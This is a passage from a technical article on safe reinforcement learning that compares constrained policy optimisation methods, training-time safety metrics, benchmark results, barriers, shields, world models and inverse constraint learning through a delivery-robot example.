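If the robot started at 50% short trips, with twice the permitted cost, three recovery steps would reduce that share to about 43%, then 36%, then 29%. A fourth, ordinary update could then reach 25%.

Each CPO update ends with a backtracking line search, which tries the full step, checks the trust region and the surrogate cost on the collected data, and shortens the step until it passes both checks. The search catches errors from the linear and quadratic approximations. It can't catch errors in the data or in the estimated cost of states that the old policy seldom visited, because it reuses the same batch and collects no new trajectories.

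Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend adding a safety margin by increasing the cost itself. In most of their experiments, the cost of a step includes the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as predicted by a model that they retrain at every update. The robot would then incur a cost for approaching the corner too fast, even on trips without a collision. In their tests, this margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

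### What "near-constraint satisfaction" means

Achiam and colleagues describe CPO as guaranteeing "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The formal statement is that, when the surrogate problem has a solution, the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the allowed excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. With a budget of 25, the theorem therefore bounds the total discounted cost at about 1,425. If each step costs at most 1, this bound is uninformative, because no policy's total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

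The problem comes from the bound on how much the agent's state visits can shift. With these settings, the proof allows the shares of time spent in each state to change by up to 14 in total, although two sets of shares can never differ by more than 2. The bound covers the worst case, in which every small change in behaviour pushes the agent further off course for the rest of the episode, and this is probably rare.

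Smaller settings reduce the allowed excess only slowly. With γ = 0.9 it is 12.7, still above the largest possible cost of 10. Reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require either ε of about 0.0007 or a trust region of about five billionths, which is the kind of tiny step that CPO was meant to avoid. The bound is informative only for very short horizons, such as the delivery robot's one-step trips, where γ is effectively zero and the bound allows no excess.

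The bound also assumes an exact solution to the surrogate problem, which the algorithm only approximates from samples, so the evidence that CPO stays "near" the limit in practice comes from experiments. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in circles while staying inside a narrower area, and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost almost exactly at the limit for the simplest robot and approximately at the limit in the other tasks. This evidence is useful, but it concerns averages, and a policy that stays close to a positive limit will sometimes be slightly above it. When the budget is zero, a policy that stays only near the limit still commits some violations.

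### Projection, first-order updates and a reshaped trust region

Later methods keep the small, checked steps but change how the algorithm finds each step or what it does when the policy exceeds its cost limit.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which splits each update into two steps. The first is a TRPO step that ignores the cost. The second is a projection to the closest policy that meets the approximated cost constraint, with distance measured by KL divergence or by the ordinary distance between parameters. PCPO needs no line search or separate recovery step. In one update, a robot at 50% short trips would go to about 57% in the reward step, then down to 25% in the projection.

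The drawback of this speed is that the trust region does not limit the projection. Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound as CPO for a policy that starts within budget, and a looser one for a policy that starts over it. For the robot at 50%, the looser bound corresponds to a trust region of 0.135 instead of 0.01, so the worst-case excess is nearly four times as large. On longer episodes, an update this large relies on data from a policy that behaved very differently from the new one. Their printed constraint also omits CPO's factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a program that follows it literally would underestimate each change in cost by a factor of 100.

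CUP also improves the reward first and then projects, but it avoids the Fisher matrix. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) builds its surrogates on generalized advantage estimation, a common way to estimate advantages from noisy data, and optimises them with ordinary gradient steps, without linear or quadratic approximations. An earlier version, *CUP* (2022), claims tighter bounds on the change in cost than those of Achiam and colleagues.

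**First-order updates.** Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error in CPO: the limited sample, the approximations of reward, cost and KL divergence, and the approximate inversion of H. They add that the resulting recovery steps waste data. Their method, FOCOPS, avoids the last two errors by first solving CPO's problem over all possible policies, not just those the network can represent. The solution has a simple form:

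π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp[(A(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ]

The temperature τ sets how far the policy moves. Actions with a high reward advantage become more likely, and actions with a high cost advantage become less likely. FOCOPS then uses gradient steps to bring the policy network as close as possible to π*, skipping data from any state where the policy has already moved too far.

In theory, FOCOPS should recalculate τ and λ for each update. Zhang, Vuong and Ross found this impractical, so they keep τ fixed and adjust λ as a Lagrangian method does, which brings back the delay that CPO avoids. With λ = 20, the robot's two routes score equally and the formula leaves its policy unchanged. A robot that takes the short route on 50% of trips would therefore keep doing so until the excess cost pushed λ above 20. FOCOPS is easier to run than CPO, but in practice it is closer to a Lagrangian method with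 a trust region than to a method that enforces the budget in every update.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, propose C-TRPO, which adds a barrier term to the KL divergence that TRPO uses to measure distance between policies. Every trust region then contains only policies within the budget, so the algorithm can take an ordinary TRPO step inside it. Penalty and barrier methods usually add such a term to the objective, which shifts the best policy. In C-TRPO the term affects only the path the policy takes during training, and the researchers prove that an idealised version with very small steps converges to the best safe policy. C-TRPO requires no more computation than CPO. Because the cost is estimated, a policy can still end up outside the budget, and C-TRPO then takes recovery steps as CPO does.

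### An example in which CPO stays safe but stops improving

Recovery steps have a side effect when the budget is zero. Wagner and colleagues show it with a small deterministic example, adapted here to the delivery robot. At the depot, the robot can enter a yard, which earns a reward of 1, or stay out and earn nothing. In the yard, it can drive fast, which causes a collision, or slowly, which does not. The best policy always enters the yard and drives slowly. It has no collisions and earns γ, because the reward comes one step later.

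Suppose the robot starts by making each choice with probability one half. A collision requires entering the yard and then driving fast, so the expected cost is proportional to the product of the two probabilities. Wagner and colleagues measure the KL divergence in a way that makes it infinite if the new policy rules out an action that the old one used. No policy in the trust region can therefore meet the budget of zero collisions, and CPO takes recovery steps forever.

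These steps only minimise cost, so they never make the robot enter the yard more often. If an update added visits, the same update without them would cause fewer collisions and stay closer to the old policy. The robot's reward can therefore never exceed γ/2, half of the optimum. In fact it falls, because each recovery step reduces collisions by making the robot both enter the yard less often and drive fast there less often. With small updates and γ close to 1, the robot ends up entering the yard on about one third of trips. By then it almost never drives fast there, so it could enter on every trip at almost no risk, but the recovery step does not reward it for entering.

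The stall in this example depends on the budget and the direction of the KL divergence. With a budget of 0.05, CPO would leave recovery once the cost was low enough, and would then send the robot into the yard more often. Achiam and colleagues measure the divergence in the opposite direction, which lets a small probability fall to exactly zero, after which the exact version of CPO could escape. Neural-network policies usually give every action some probability, so they cannot escape this way. The stall is consistent with CPO's low rewards at a limit of 0 in the Car Circle test.

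### Requiring part of the achievable cost reduction

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO, short for Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, to avoid this stall. At each update, the algorithm estimates the lowest cost c* that any policy in the trust region could reach. It then requires only a fraction β of that reduction and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_k) − β(J_c(π_k) − c*)

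Some policy always satisfies this constraint, so the algorithm needs no recovery step. With β = 1, the method is equivalent to CPO with a budget of zero. In the yard example, a β below 1 lets the robot use part of the trust region to drive more slowly in the yard instead of avoiding it. In finite problems with exact updates, the cost still falls to its lowest achievable level, and Wagner and colleagues prove that for β below 1 the reward also converges to the best possible at that cost.

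The practical version calculates two steps, one that increases the reward as fast as possible and one that lowers the cost as fast as possible. It then mixes them, using just enough of the cost step to achieve the required cost reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 6. With β = 0.75, the update has to lower the cost by 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, so the mixture is about 81% cost step and 19% reward step. If the reward step alone lowers the cost enough, the algorithm uses only that step.

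The researchers also measured the angle between each update and the direction that increases reward fastest. In Car Circle, the angles for SB-TRPO were mostly 60 to 70 degrees, so its updates also increased the reward. For CPO and C-TRPO, they were around 90 degrees or more, which suggests that both methods spent much of training in recovery. This supports the explanation from the yard example, although the measurements come from the researchers who proposed SB-TRPO.

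In SB-TRPO, a lower β gives more reward but less safety. The method cannot target an arbitrary positive budget such as 0.05. Its researchers assume that training happens in simulation, where violations do no harm, and they recommend additional safeguards when the agent is in use.

### Choosing between a trust region and a multiplier

The table compares the methods by how they form an update and what they do when the policy is over budget.

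| Method | How it forms an update | When the policy is too far over budget | Needs the Fisher matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Best reward within the trust region and the budget | Lowers cost only | yes |
| PCPO | Reward step, then projection | Projects back to the budget | yes |
| CUP | Reward step, then projection, by ordinary gradients | Projects back to the budget | no |
| FOCOPS | Best policy in theory, then a network close to it | Raises the multiplier | no |
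| C-TRPO | Reward step in a region without unsafe policies | Lowers cost only | yes |
| SB-TRPO | Mixture of a reward step and a cost step | No change, every update lowers cost | yes |

The main reason to choose CPO or a close relative is that violations during training matter, for example because a physical robot is learning among people. Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method that used the same trust-region updates, so the comparison mainly tested how each method sets the multiplier. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often exceeded it during training. In one task, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around update 350, and then its cost jumped because the multiplier had not adjusted quickly enough. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 prevented violations for the simplest robot but could substantially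 reduce its reward. CPO doesn't need a starting multiplier, but it does need a first policy that is within the limit, or recovery steps to reach one.

A Lagrange multiplier is the better choice when only the final policy matters, because CPO requires a second-order trust-region update. Belouadah and colleagues identify the matrix calculations in these updates as their main drawback, and note that simpler methods often do as well or better in simulated control tasks. CPO's theoretical guarantee is not a reason to choose it, since at common settings the guarantee is too loose to rule anything out.

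In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam writes that Safety Gym revealed the limits of CPO and led him to work on PID Lagrangian methods, which he found more stable and robust on those tasks. With a budget of zero, the Lagrange multiplier can only rise and CPO may never leave recovery, so SB-TRPO has the strongest case if training can take place in simulation.

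## Counting and limiting violations during training

An agent that trains in a simulator can crash without hurting anyone, so only its final policy matters, but one that trains on real streets can do harm from its first trip. A comparison of training methods therefore has to assess separately whether the final policy is within the budget, how much cost the agent incurred while learning, and how bad its worst episodes were. If the delivery robot takes the short route on each of its first 1,000 trips, has 200 collisions, and then switches permanently to the long route, its final policy is perfectly safe despite the collisions during training.

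### Four measures

The average cost per episode at the end of training measures how safe the final policy is. To measure safety throughout training, Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of training steps. If each episode has T steps and the budget is d, the average training episode met the budget when the cost rate times T is at most d. They prefer this to counting only the excess over the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk.

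The cost rate also allows rough comparisons between runs of different lengths. The robot with 200 early collisions has a cost rate of 0.2 after 1,000 trips, 0.05 after 4,000 and 0.02 after 10,000, although the number of collisions stays the same. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

The third measure is the share of episodes without any violation, which Wagner and colleagues call the safety probability. It fits a zero-cost constraint well, but it treats an episode with one step that incurs a cost the same as an episode with 500 such steps.

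The fourth measure is the longest run of costly steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long stay in a forbidden area is worse than several brief visits with the same total cost. Their metric is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC, and they compute it as follows:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of costly steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
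2. For each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates, keep the highest of these values.
3. Average the values over the batches in one third of training. Their published figures use only the worst 10% of batches.

If a robot crosses a danger zone 20 times in a 1,000-step episode, for one step each time, its longest run in the zone is 0.001 of the episode. If it enters once and stays for 20 steps, its longest run is 0.02 of the episode. The total cost is 20 in both cases.

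### Safety Gym

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, researchers had no standard way to compare methods on safety during training. Its 18 constrained environments combine three tasks, three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged robot) and two obstacle densities. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe path.

The researchers trained each method three times per environment, for 10 million steps with the point and the car and 100 million with the four-legged robot. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the budget was 25 costly steps per episode. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO, which ignored the cost.

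| Method | Reward | Excess over the budget at the end | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO kept far more of the reward than the Lagrangian methods but exceeded the budget in almost every environment. Ray and colleagues rank any agent over the budget below any agent within it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods. This surprised them because the original CPO experiments had favored CPO. They attributed the result to approximation errors and inferred that the new environments were harder. Their version of CPO also left out the failure predictor that served as a safety margin in the original experiments, so the test does not cover CPO as its inventors recommended using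 it. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the methods may not have performed at their best.

With the four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods kept to the budget largely because the robot never learned the task. PPO-Lagrangian earned none of PPO's reward, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 5%. CPO earned 55% of PPO's reward with that robot, but its excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's.

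Even a method that stays exactly on this budget throughout 10 million steps takes 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues identify a basic reason why such numbers are hard to reduce. Methods that learn only from fresh experience, without a memory of old data or a model of the world, must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them.

### Zero budgets on harder tasks

Safety-Gymnasium added new tasks to the Safety Gym collection and a library of ready-made algorithms. Wagner and colleagues used both to compare SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven tasks. They set every budget to zero and trained each method for 20 million steps with five random seeds. The table shows the four harder tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals or push a box among hazards. For each, it compares SB-TRPO with the method that had the most episodes without a violation.

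| Task | SB-TRPO, episodes without a violation | SB-TRPO, safe reward | Safest other method | Its episodes without a violation | Its safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | RCPO | 84% | −0.48 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | CPO | 93% | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | C-TRPO | 88% | −2.2 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | C-TRPO | 89% | −1.9 |

No method came close to 100% violation-free episodes on these tasks. The safest methods also had negative rewards, while a robot that never moved would earn about 0. The speed-limit tasks were easier. SB-TRPO kept 100% of episodes free of violations with a hopping robot and 98% with a swimming one. CPO did equally well with the hopping robot but earned almost no reward with the swimmer.

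The published averages also give a rough estimate of how severe the violations were. In Point Goal, SB-TRPO's average cost was 18 per episode, within the usual budget of 25. But 68% of episodes had no cost at all, so the other 32% averaged about 56 costly steps each. C-TRPO had violations in only 12% of episodes, but its average cost was 8.7, so those episodes averaged about 73 costly steps each.

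Wagner and colleagues suspect that the remaining violations come partly from rare cost signals and noisy estimates based on limited samples, which affect all these methods. They measured the cost over the last 50 episodes of each run and treated safety during training as out of scope. Their results are therefore good evidence about the final policies, but they don't show how safe the policies were during the 20 million steps before that.

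Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) also set the target cost to zero in *GUARD*, a benchmark of 72 test suites with robots that include arms and a drone. They built every method on the same TRPO code, so only the safety components differed. None of the constrained methods reliably reached zero violations. Lagrangian methods were generally safer but earned less reward, especially with complex robots. CPO and PCPO earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained training but had more violations.

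This matches the Safety Gym results but not those of Wagner and colleagues, where CPO was among the safest methods but earned very little reward. The two studies used different tasks and code. The ranking of CPO against Lagrangian methods seems to depend on such details, so a designer should test both on the actual task.

### Circle2D and long violations

Eckel and colleagues tested EMCC on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task of their own. In Circle2D, an agent starts to the right of a circular forbidden region and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. The best allowed position is at the end of a corridor that enters the circle from the left, so the agent has to go around the circle to reach it. An episode has 50 steps, each step in the forbidden region costs 1, and the budget is 5.

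The task has four levels. On level 0 the boundary is a wall that the agent can touch but not cross, and on level 1 it can be crossed. Levels 2 and 3 add notches in the circle, where a cautious agent can get stuck with a mediocre reward. The researchers trained five methods for a million steps, with three seeds each. On level 1, only SAC-LB reached the corridor within the budget. SAC-LB extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored data, with a penalty that grows as the cost nears the limit. On levels 2 and 3, no method reached the corridor safely.

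On level 3, which method looks safer depends on the measure. The comparison is between CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits the mean cost of the worst half of outcomes:

| Measure | CPO | WCSAC | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of the final policy (budget 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 | WCSAC |
| Cost rate during training | 0.11 | 0.11 | equal |
| EMCC in the last third of training | 0.20 | 0.50 | CPO |

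In its worst batches late in training, WCSAC stayed in the forbidden region for half an episode without a break. The cost rate does not show this. The comparison favours WCSAC, because CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one, and the highest of ten values is usually higher than a single one. The same difference makes EMCC unreliable when CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian looks worse than a SAC method.

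EMCC can also be low for an unsafe policy. On levels 1 to 3, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to go straight through the forbidden region. On level 2, the crossing took about nine steps, or 0.18 of an episode, which gave TRPO-Lagrangian the lowest EMCC of the five methods late in training. Its cost was still 9, almost twice the budget. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, which shows the cost of such a policy staying constant above the limit.

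The cost per episode has a similar flaw when episodes can end early. In a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB in the first third of training, but its episodes were also much shorter, and a robot that soon falls over has little time to break the speed limit. Relative to episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian's longest violations were worse than SAC-LB's (0.85 against 0.76).

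### How safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Theorists usually measure violations during training with regret, a running total of how far each policy was from the target. For a cost budget, the simplest version adds up J_c(π) − d over all rounds of training. A policy under the budget adds a negative number, which cancels part of another policy's violation.

In Lagrangian training with a step size of 40, the delivery robot repeats a cycle after the first few rounds, with one round on the short route and three on the long route. The short round exceeds the budget by 0.15 and each long round is 0.05 under it, so the differences from the budget sum to exactly zero over each cycle. A stricter measure sums max(0, J_c(π) − d), which keeps rounds under the budget from offsetting rounds over it.

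| Rounds of training | Rounds on the short route | Sum with cancellation | Sum without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 253 | 0.6 | 38 |

If policies below the limit can cancel out violations by others, the average violation shrinks towards zero, and one can prove that the algorithm meets the constraint on average. The total without cancellation keeps growing, because a quarter of all policies have four times the permitted collision rate.

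Whether this matters depends on the harm. If each collision is equally bad, a robot that cycles has as many collisions in the long run as one that takes the short route on 25% of trips, so the sum with cancellation is a fair measure. The sum is misleading when later trips can't make up for a bad period, for example if the city bans the robots after 20 collisions in one day.

*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) compares what several algorithms guarantee and how many samples they need. In the table, ε is how far the reward may fall short of the best possible.

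| Algorithm | Samples grow with | Guarantee on violations | Needs a simulator that can start in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD | 1/ε² | at most ε on average | yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | 1/ε⁴ | zero on average | no |
| LB-SGD | 1/ε⁶ | every policy within the budget, with high probability | no |
| RPG-PD | 1/ε¹⁴ | last policy within the budget | yes |

Halving ε multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 4 for NPG-PD, 16 for C-NPG-PDA, 64 for LB-SGD and 16,384 for RPG-PD. The algorithms make different assumptions about the policy class, so these differences can't be attributed to their guarantees alone. C-NPG-PDA and LB-SGD have the most similar assumptions, and LB-SGD's bound has an extra factor of 1/ε² because it keeps every policy within the budget.

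### What a safe starting policy changes

A robot with no information about either route can't guarantee that its first trip will be safe. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. Methods that stay within the budget throughout training therefore start from a policy already known to be safe, usually with some budget to spare.

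Suppose the designer knows that the long route is free of collisions but knows nothing about the short one. Even if every short trip ends in a collision, the robot can take the short route on 5% of trips and stay within its budget of 0.05. These trips provide data that justify taking the short route more often.

Algorithms that work this way are often called optimistic-pessimistic. They assume the highest reward consistent with the data, which encourages the agent to try uncertain actions, and the highest cost consistent with the data, which keeps it within the budget. For the delivery robot, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that the true collision rate exceeds with probability at most 5%. The table assumes that the robot always observes a collision rate of exactly 20% and updates its policy every 1,000 trips.

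| Trips | Share on the short route | Short trips so far | Upper bound on the collision rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 5% | 50 | 37% | 6.2 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 13.4% | 184 | 29% | 6.5 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 17.2% | 356 | 26% | 6.7 |

The robot's share of trips on the short route rises toward the best value, 25%. Because it is cautious, it earns about 1,600 fewer points of reward over the 3,000 trips than a robot that knew the collision rate from the start. A smaller safety margin makes learning slower. If the long route had a 4% collision rate, the robot could take the short route on only about 1% of trips at first, so it would have about ten short trips to learn from in the first 1,000.

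Ni and Kamgarpour write that this approach keeps the agent safe during learning, with high probability, and converges to a good policy. But the agent needs an accurate model of the environment, which can be hard to compute for complex environments. Vignola and colleagues add that the strongest guarantees are for problems small enough to store in a table, and that these methods do not scale well to continuous problems.

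### Log-barrier steps

Ni and Kamgarpour avoid the model. They adapt LB-SGD, an algorithm from *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which adds the logarithm of the unused budget to the objective:

maximise J(π) + η log(d − J_c(π))

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so a policy that starts inside the budget has a growing incentive to stay there. The gradient of this objective is the same as that of a Lagrangian with the multiplier λ = η/(d − J_c). This multiplier rises before the policy exceeds the budget, whereas an ordinary one rises afterwards. With η = 0.1, the multiplier is 2 for a delivery robot that always takes the long route. It reaches 20, the value at which the two routes tie, when the robot takes the short route on 22.5% of trips and the collision rate is 0.045. The robot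 stops there and earns 0.1 points less reward per trip than it would at the 25% the budget allows. A smaller η brings it closer to 25%.

A barrier keeps the policy inside the budget only if no update jumps across it. LB-SGD therefore limits each step according to the unused budget and how sharply the reward and cost can change. It has to estimate the unused budget from sampled episodes, which is the main reason it needs so much data. With 12.5% short trips, the collision rate and the unused budget are both 0.025, and the robot needs about 160 trips to estimate the unused budget with a standard error of half its value. With 22.5% short trips, the unused budget is 0.005, and a single estimate with the same relative error takes about 6,900 trips.

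The guarantee also requires a safe starting policy, as *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025) notes, and two technical conditions on the policy class. Roughly, any parameter change that affects behaviour must affect it noticeably, and the class must be able to represent good improvements. "Safe" here means that every policy during training has an expected cost within the budget, so the delivery robot may still average up to 50 collisions per 1,000 trips. The method does not work with a budget of zero, because no policy then has any unused budget and the logarithm of zero or a negative number is undefined.

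Practical evidence on barriers is mixed. The 2022 paper reports that policies stayed within their constraints throughout on Safety Gym tasks when LB-SGD was run on top of LAMBDA, a method that learns a model of the environment. The success of SAC-LB on Circle2D also supports using barriers. But in GUARD, TRPO-IPO was worse on both reward and safety than the two Lagrangian methods that Zhao and colleagues grouped with it. TRPO-IPO adds a logarithmic barrier to TRPO but lacks LB-SGD's rules for the step size.

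### Shields

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces the action if it is unsafe. It does not change the training algorithm. In the version of the two-route example where all collisions happen at one blind corner, and only when the robot drives fast, a shield could prevent them by capping the speed at that corner. If driving slowly there does not reduce the reward, the robot could then take the short route on every trip, for an average reward of 10 instead of 7.

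Shielding assumes that the shield can predict which actions are unsafe, so someone has to know the hazards beforehand or the shield has to discover them. Wagner and colleagues write that shields typically need an accurate model of how the environment responds to actions, and that looking several steps ahead can take a lot of computation.

Some methods learn the prediction instead. The Safety Layer method, one of two such methods in GUARD, predicts the cost of the next step as a linear function of the action and finds the closest action that keeps it within a limit:

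minimise ½‖a − a_ref‖² subject to c + g(s)·a ≤ d

Here a_ref is the action that the policy proposes, c is the current cost, and g(s) is a learned estimate of how the action changes the cost. Suppose the cost measures how close the robot is to a wall. If c is 0.3, the limit is 0.8 and each metre per second adds 0.5, the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second. If the policy proposes 1.6, the layer changes it to 1.

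Zhao and colleagues found that the linear prediction worked very well with a drone and a three-joint arm but failed with a four-legged robot, whose movements are far from linear. This may explain why they rank the action-correcting methods differently in two passages. In the first, they write that these methods reduce cost better than CPO and Lagrangian methods. In the second, based on four test suites with both simple and complex robots, they rank these methods last for safety.

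The experiment also carried a risk during training that the final results leave out. To get data for the safety component, the researchers trained these agents without any constraint for the first third of the run. A shield learned this way can protect people after training, but during that first third the robot is as dangerous as one without a shield.

### Learned world models

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and action, so the agent can try out a risky policy in imagination. The danger is that the model may be wrong where the agent has little data. Vignola and colleagues address this with SBSRL, which requires a policy to be safe in many plausible models at once. Each episode has the following steps:

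1. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, to all data so far.
2. Adjust a fixed set of randomly drawn models so that each stays within the range that the data allow.
3. Find the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the expected cost below a slightly reduced budget in every one of these models.
4. Require the policy to visit states where the model is still uncertain by at least a set amount, so that the agent keeps learning.
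5. Run the policy for one episode and add the data.

Training stops when no safe policy can satisfy step 4, because by then every safe policy visits only familiar states. For the delivery robot, the models might put the short route's collision rate at 10%, 20% and 35%. Step 3 lets the robot take the short route at most about 14% of the time, because the policy must be safe even if the 35% estimate is right. That share rises as the data rule out the most pessimistic model.

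Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires a rough initial model with a known limit on its error, and a policy that is safe by some margin in every model within that limit. The final policy is nearly the best of those the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous path of safe policies. If a better policy lies beyond an unsafe region, the agent may never find it. For example, a car that can drive safely at 20 or at 60, but not at the speeds in between, could be stuck at 20.

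The algorithm can need an enormous number of models, because at least one has to be close to the truth in every dimension of the state. If a random model has about a 0.7% chance of being close enough in one dimension, its chance of being close enough in all four dimensions of a four-dimensional state is about two in a billion. The algorithm then needs about 1.5 billion models to be 95% sure of a close one. The researchers say that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover results obtained with fewer models.

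In two simulated balancing tasks with five seeds, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked safety only in the average model violated the constraint in both tasks, which is good evidence that the additional models matter. The researchers also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tyres, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. Starting from recorded drives, the car improved its reward on the track in three runs while staying within the limit. This experiment used a group of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem does not cover its result.

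The method limits the expected cost of an episode, not the cost of each step. Someone also has to return the car to the start after every run. Like the log barrier, the method needs a positive budget, because the starting policy's cost must be below the budget by some margin and no policy can have a cost below zero.

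## Learning the constraint from demonstrations

Every training method described so far needs a cost function. Some rules are hard to write as one, such as how much room a delivery robot should give people waiting at a bus stop, yet a careful human driver follows them easily. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer such a rule from recordings of people who obey it. It assumes the reward is known and looks for the constraint that best explains what the demonstrators avoid.

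Learning a constraint from demonstrations is a narrower problem than inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the whole reward function from behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any policy optimal. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the task is often easy to write as a reward, so only the prohibitions need to be learned. In their example, a lion occupies the shorter of two bridges. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the shorter bridge. The demonstrators take the longer one, and a learner that knows the reward can infer that the shorter bridge is off limits without knowing why.

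Most methods assume a budget of zero, so the constraint is a set of forbidden states and actions, and the size of the cost does not matter.

### Finding the most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy rule. A path ξ with total reward R(ξ) then has the probability

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z if the constraint permits ξ, and 0 otherwise

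Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted paths. The number β measures how strongly the demonstrators favor paths with high reward. At β = 0 they choose among the permitted paths at random, and when β is very large they almost always take the best one.

In the two-route example, the short route has a reward of 10 and the long route has a reward of 6. With β = 1 and no ban, a demonstrator takes the long route with probability 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 0.018. If the short route is banned, the probability is 1. Each long trip therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by about 56. A designer who starts with a 1% probability of a ban should raise it to 36% after one long trip and 97% after two.

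These numbers depend heavily on β. With β = 0.1, a demonstrator takes the long route on 40% of trips even without a ban, so five long trips in a row multiply the odds of a ban by only about 96, compared with 530 million for β = 1. Scobee and Sastry assume that the scale of the reward already reflects the right β.

When there are many possible bans, the most likely one removes as much of the predicted behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. Taken literally, this means banning everything the demonstrators did not do. To avoid that, Scobee and Sastry add small bans one at a time:

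1. For every state, action and feature (such as driving on grass), calculate the share of paths that would include it under the known reward and the bans so far.
2. Ban the one with the highest share that appears in no demonstration.
3. Stop when a further ban would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the predicted behaviour by less than a threshold.

Suppose there is also a route through a park with a reward of 3, and every demonstrator takes the long route. Banning the short route reduces the divergence by about 4. Banning the park too would reduce it by only 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used. The method leaves the park permitted, which is a mistake if the park is dangerous rather than merely slow. It can only find bans on things the demonstrators would otherwise have wanted to do. If a later task makes the park attractive, the learned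 constraint will not keep the robot out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective with a penalty on the size of the constraint set, which also discourages unnecessary bans.

On a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found real constraints but missed a ban on one diagonal move, because an agent would have had no reason to make that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions fitted the data closely, but many of the bans it inferred were false. Scobee and Sastry also learned a reward from walks without an obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around one. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and banned three free squares.

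### Guess, train, compare, revise

The step-by-step method needs a table of states and known transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues replace the table with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The cost of an action is 1 − ζ. Their training loop works as follows:

1. Start with a guess for ζ.
2. Solve the CMDP with this cost, using a Lagrangian method with an entropy bonus.
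3. Compare the resulting policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Lower ζ for what the policy does more often than the demonstrators, raise it for what they do more often, and return to step 2.

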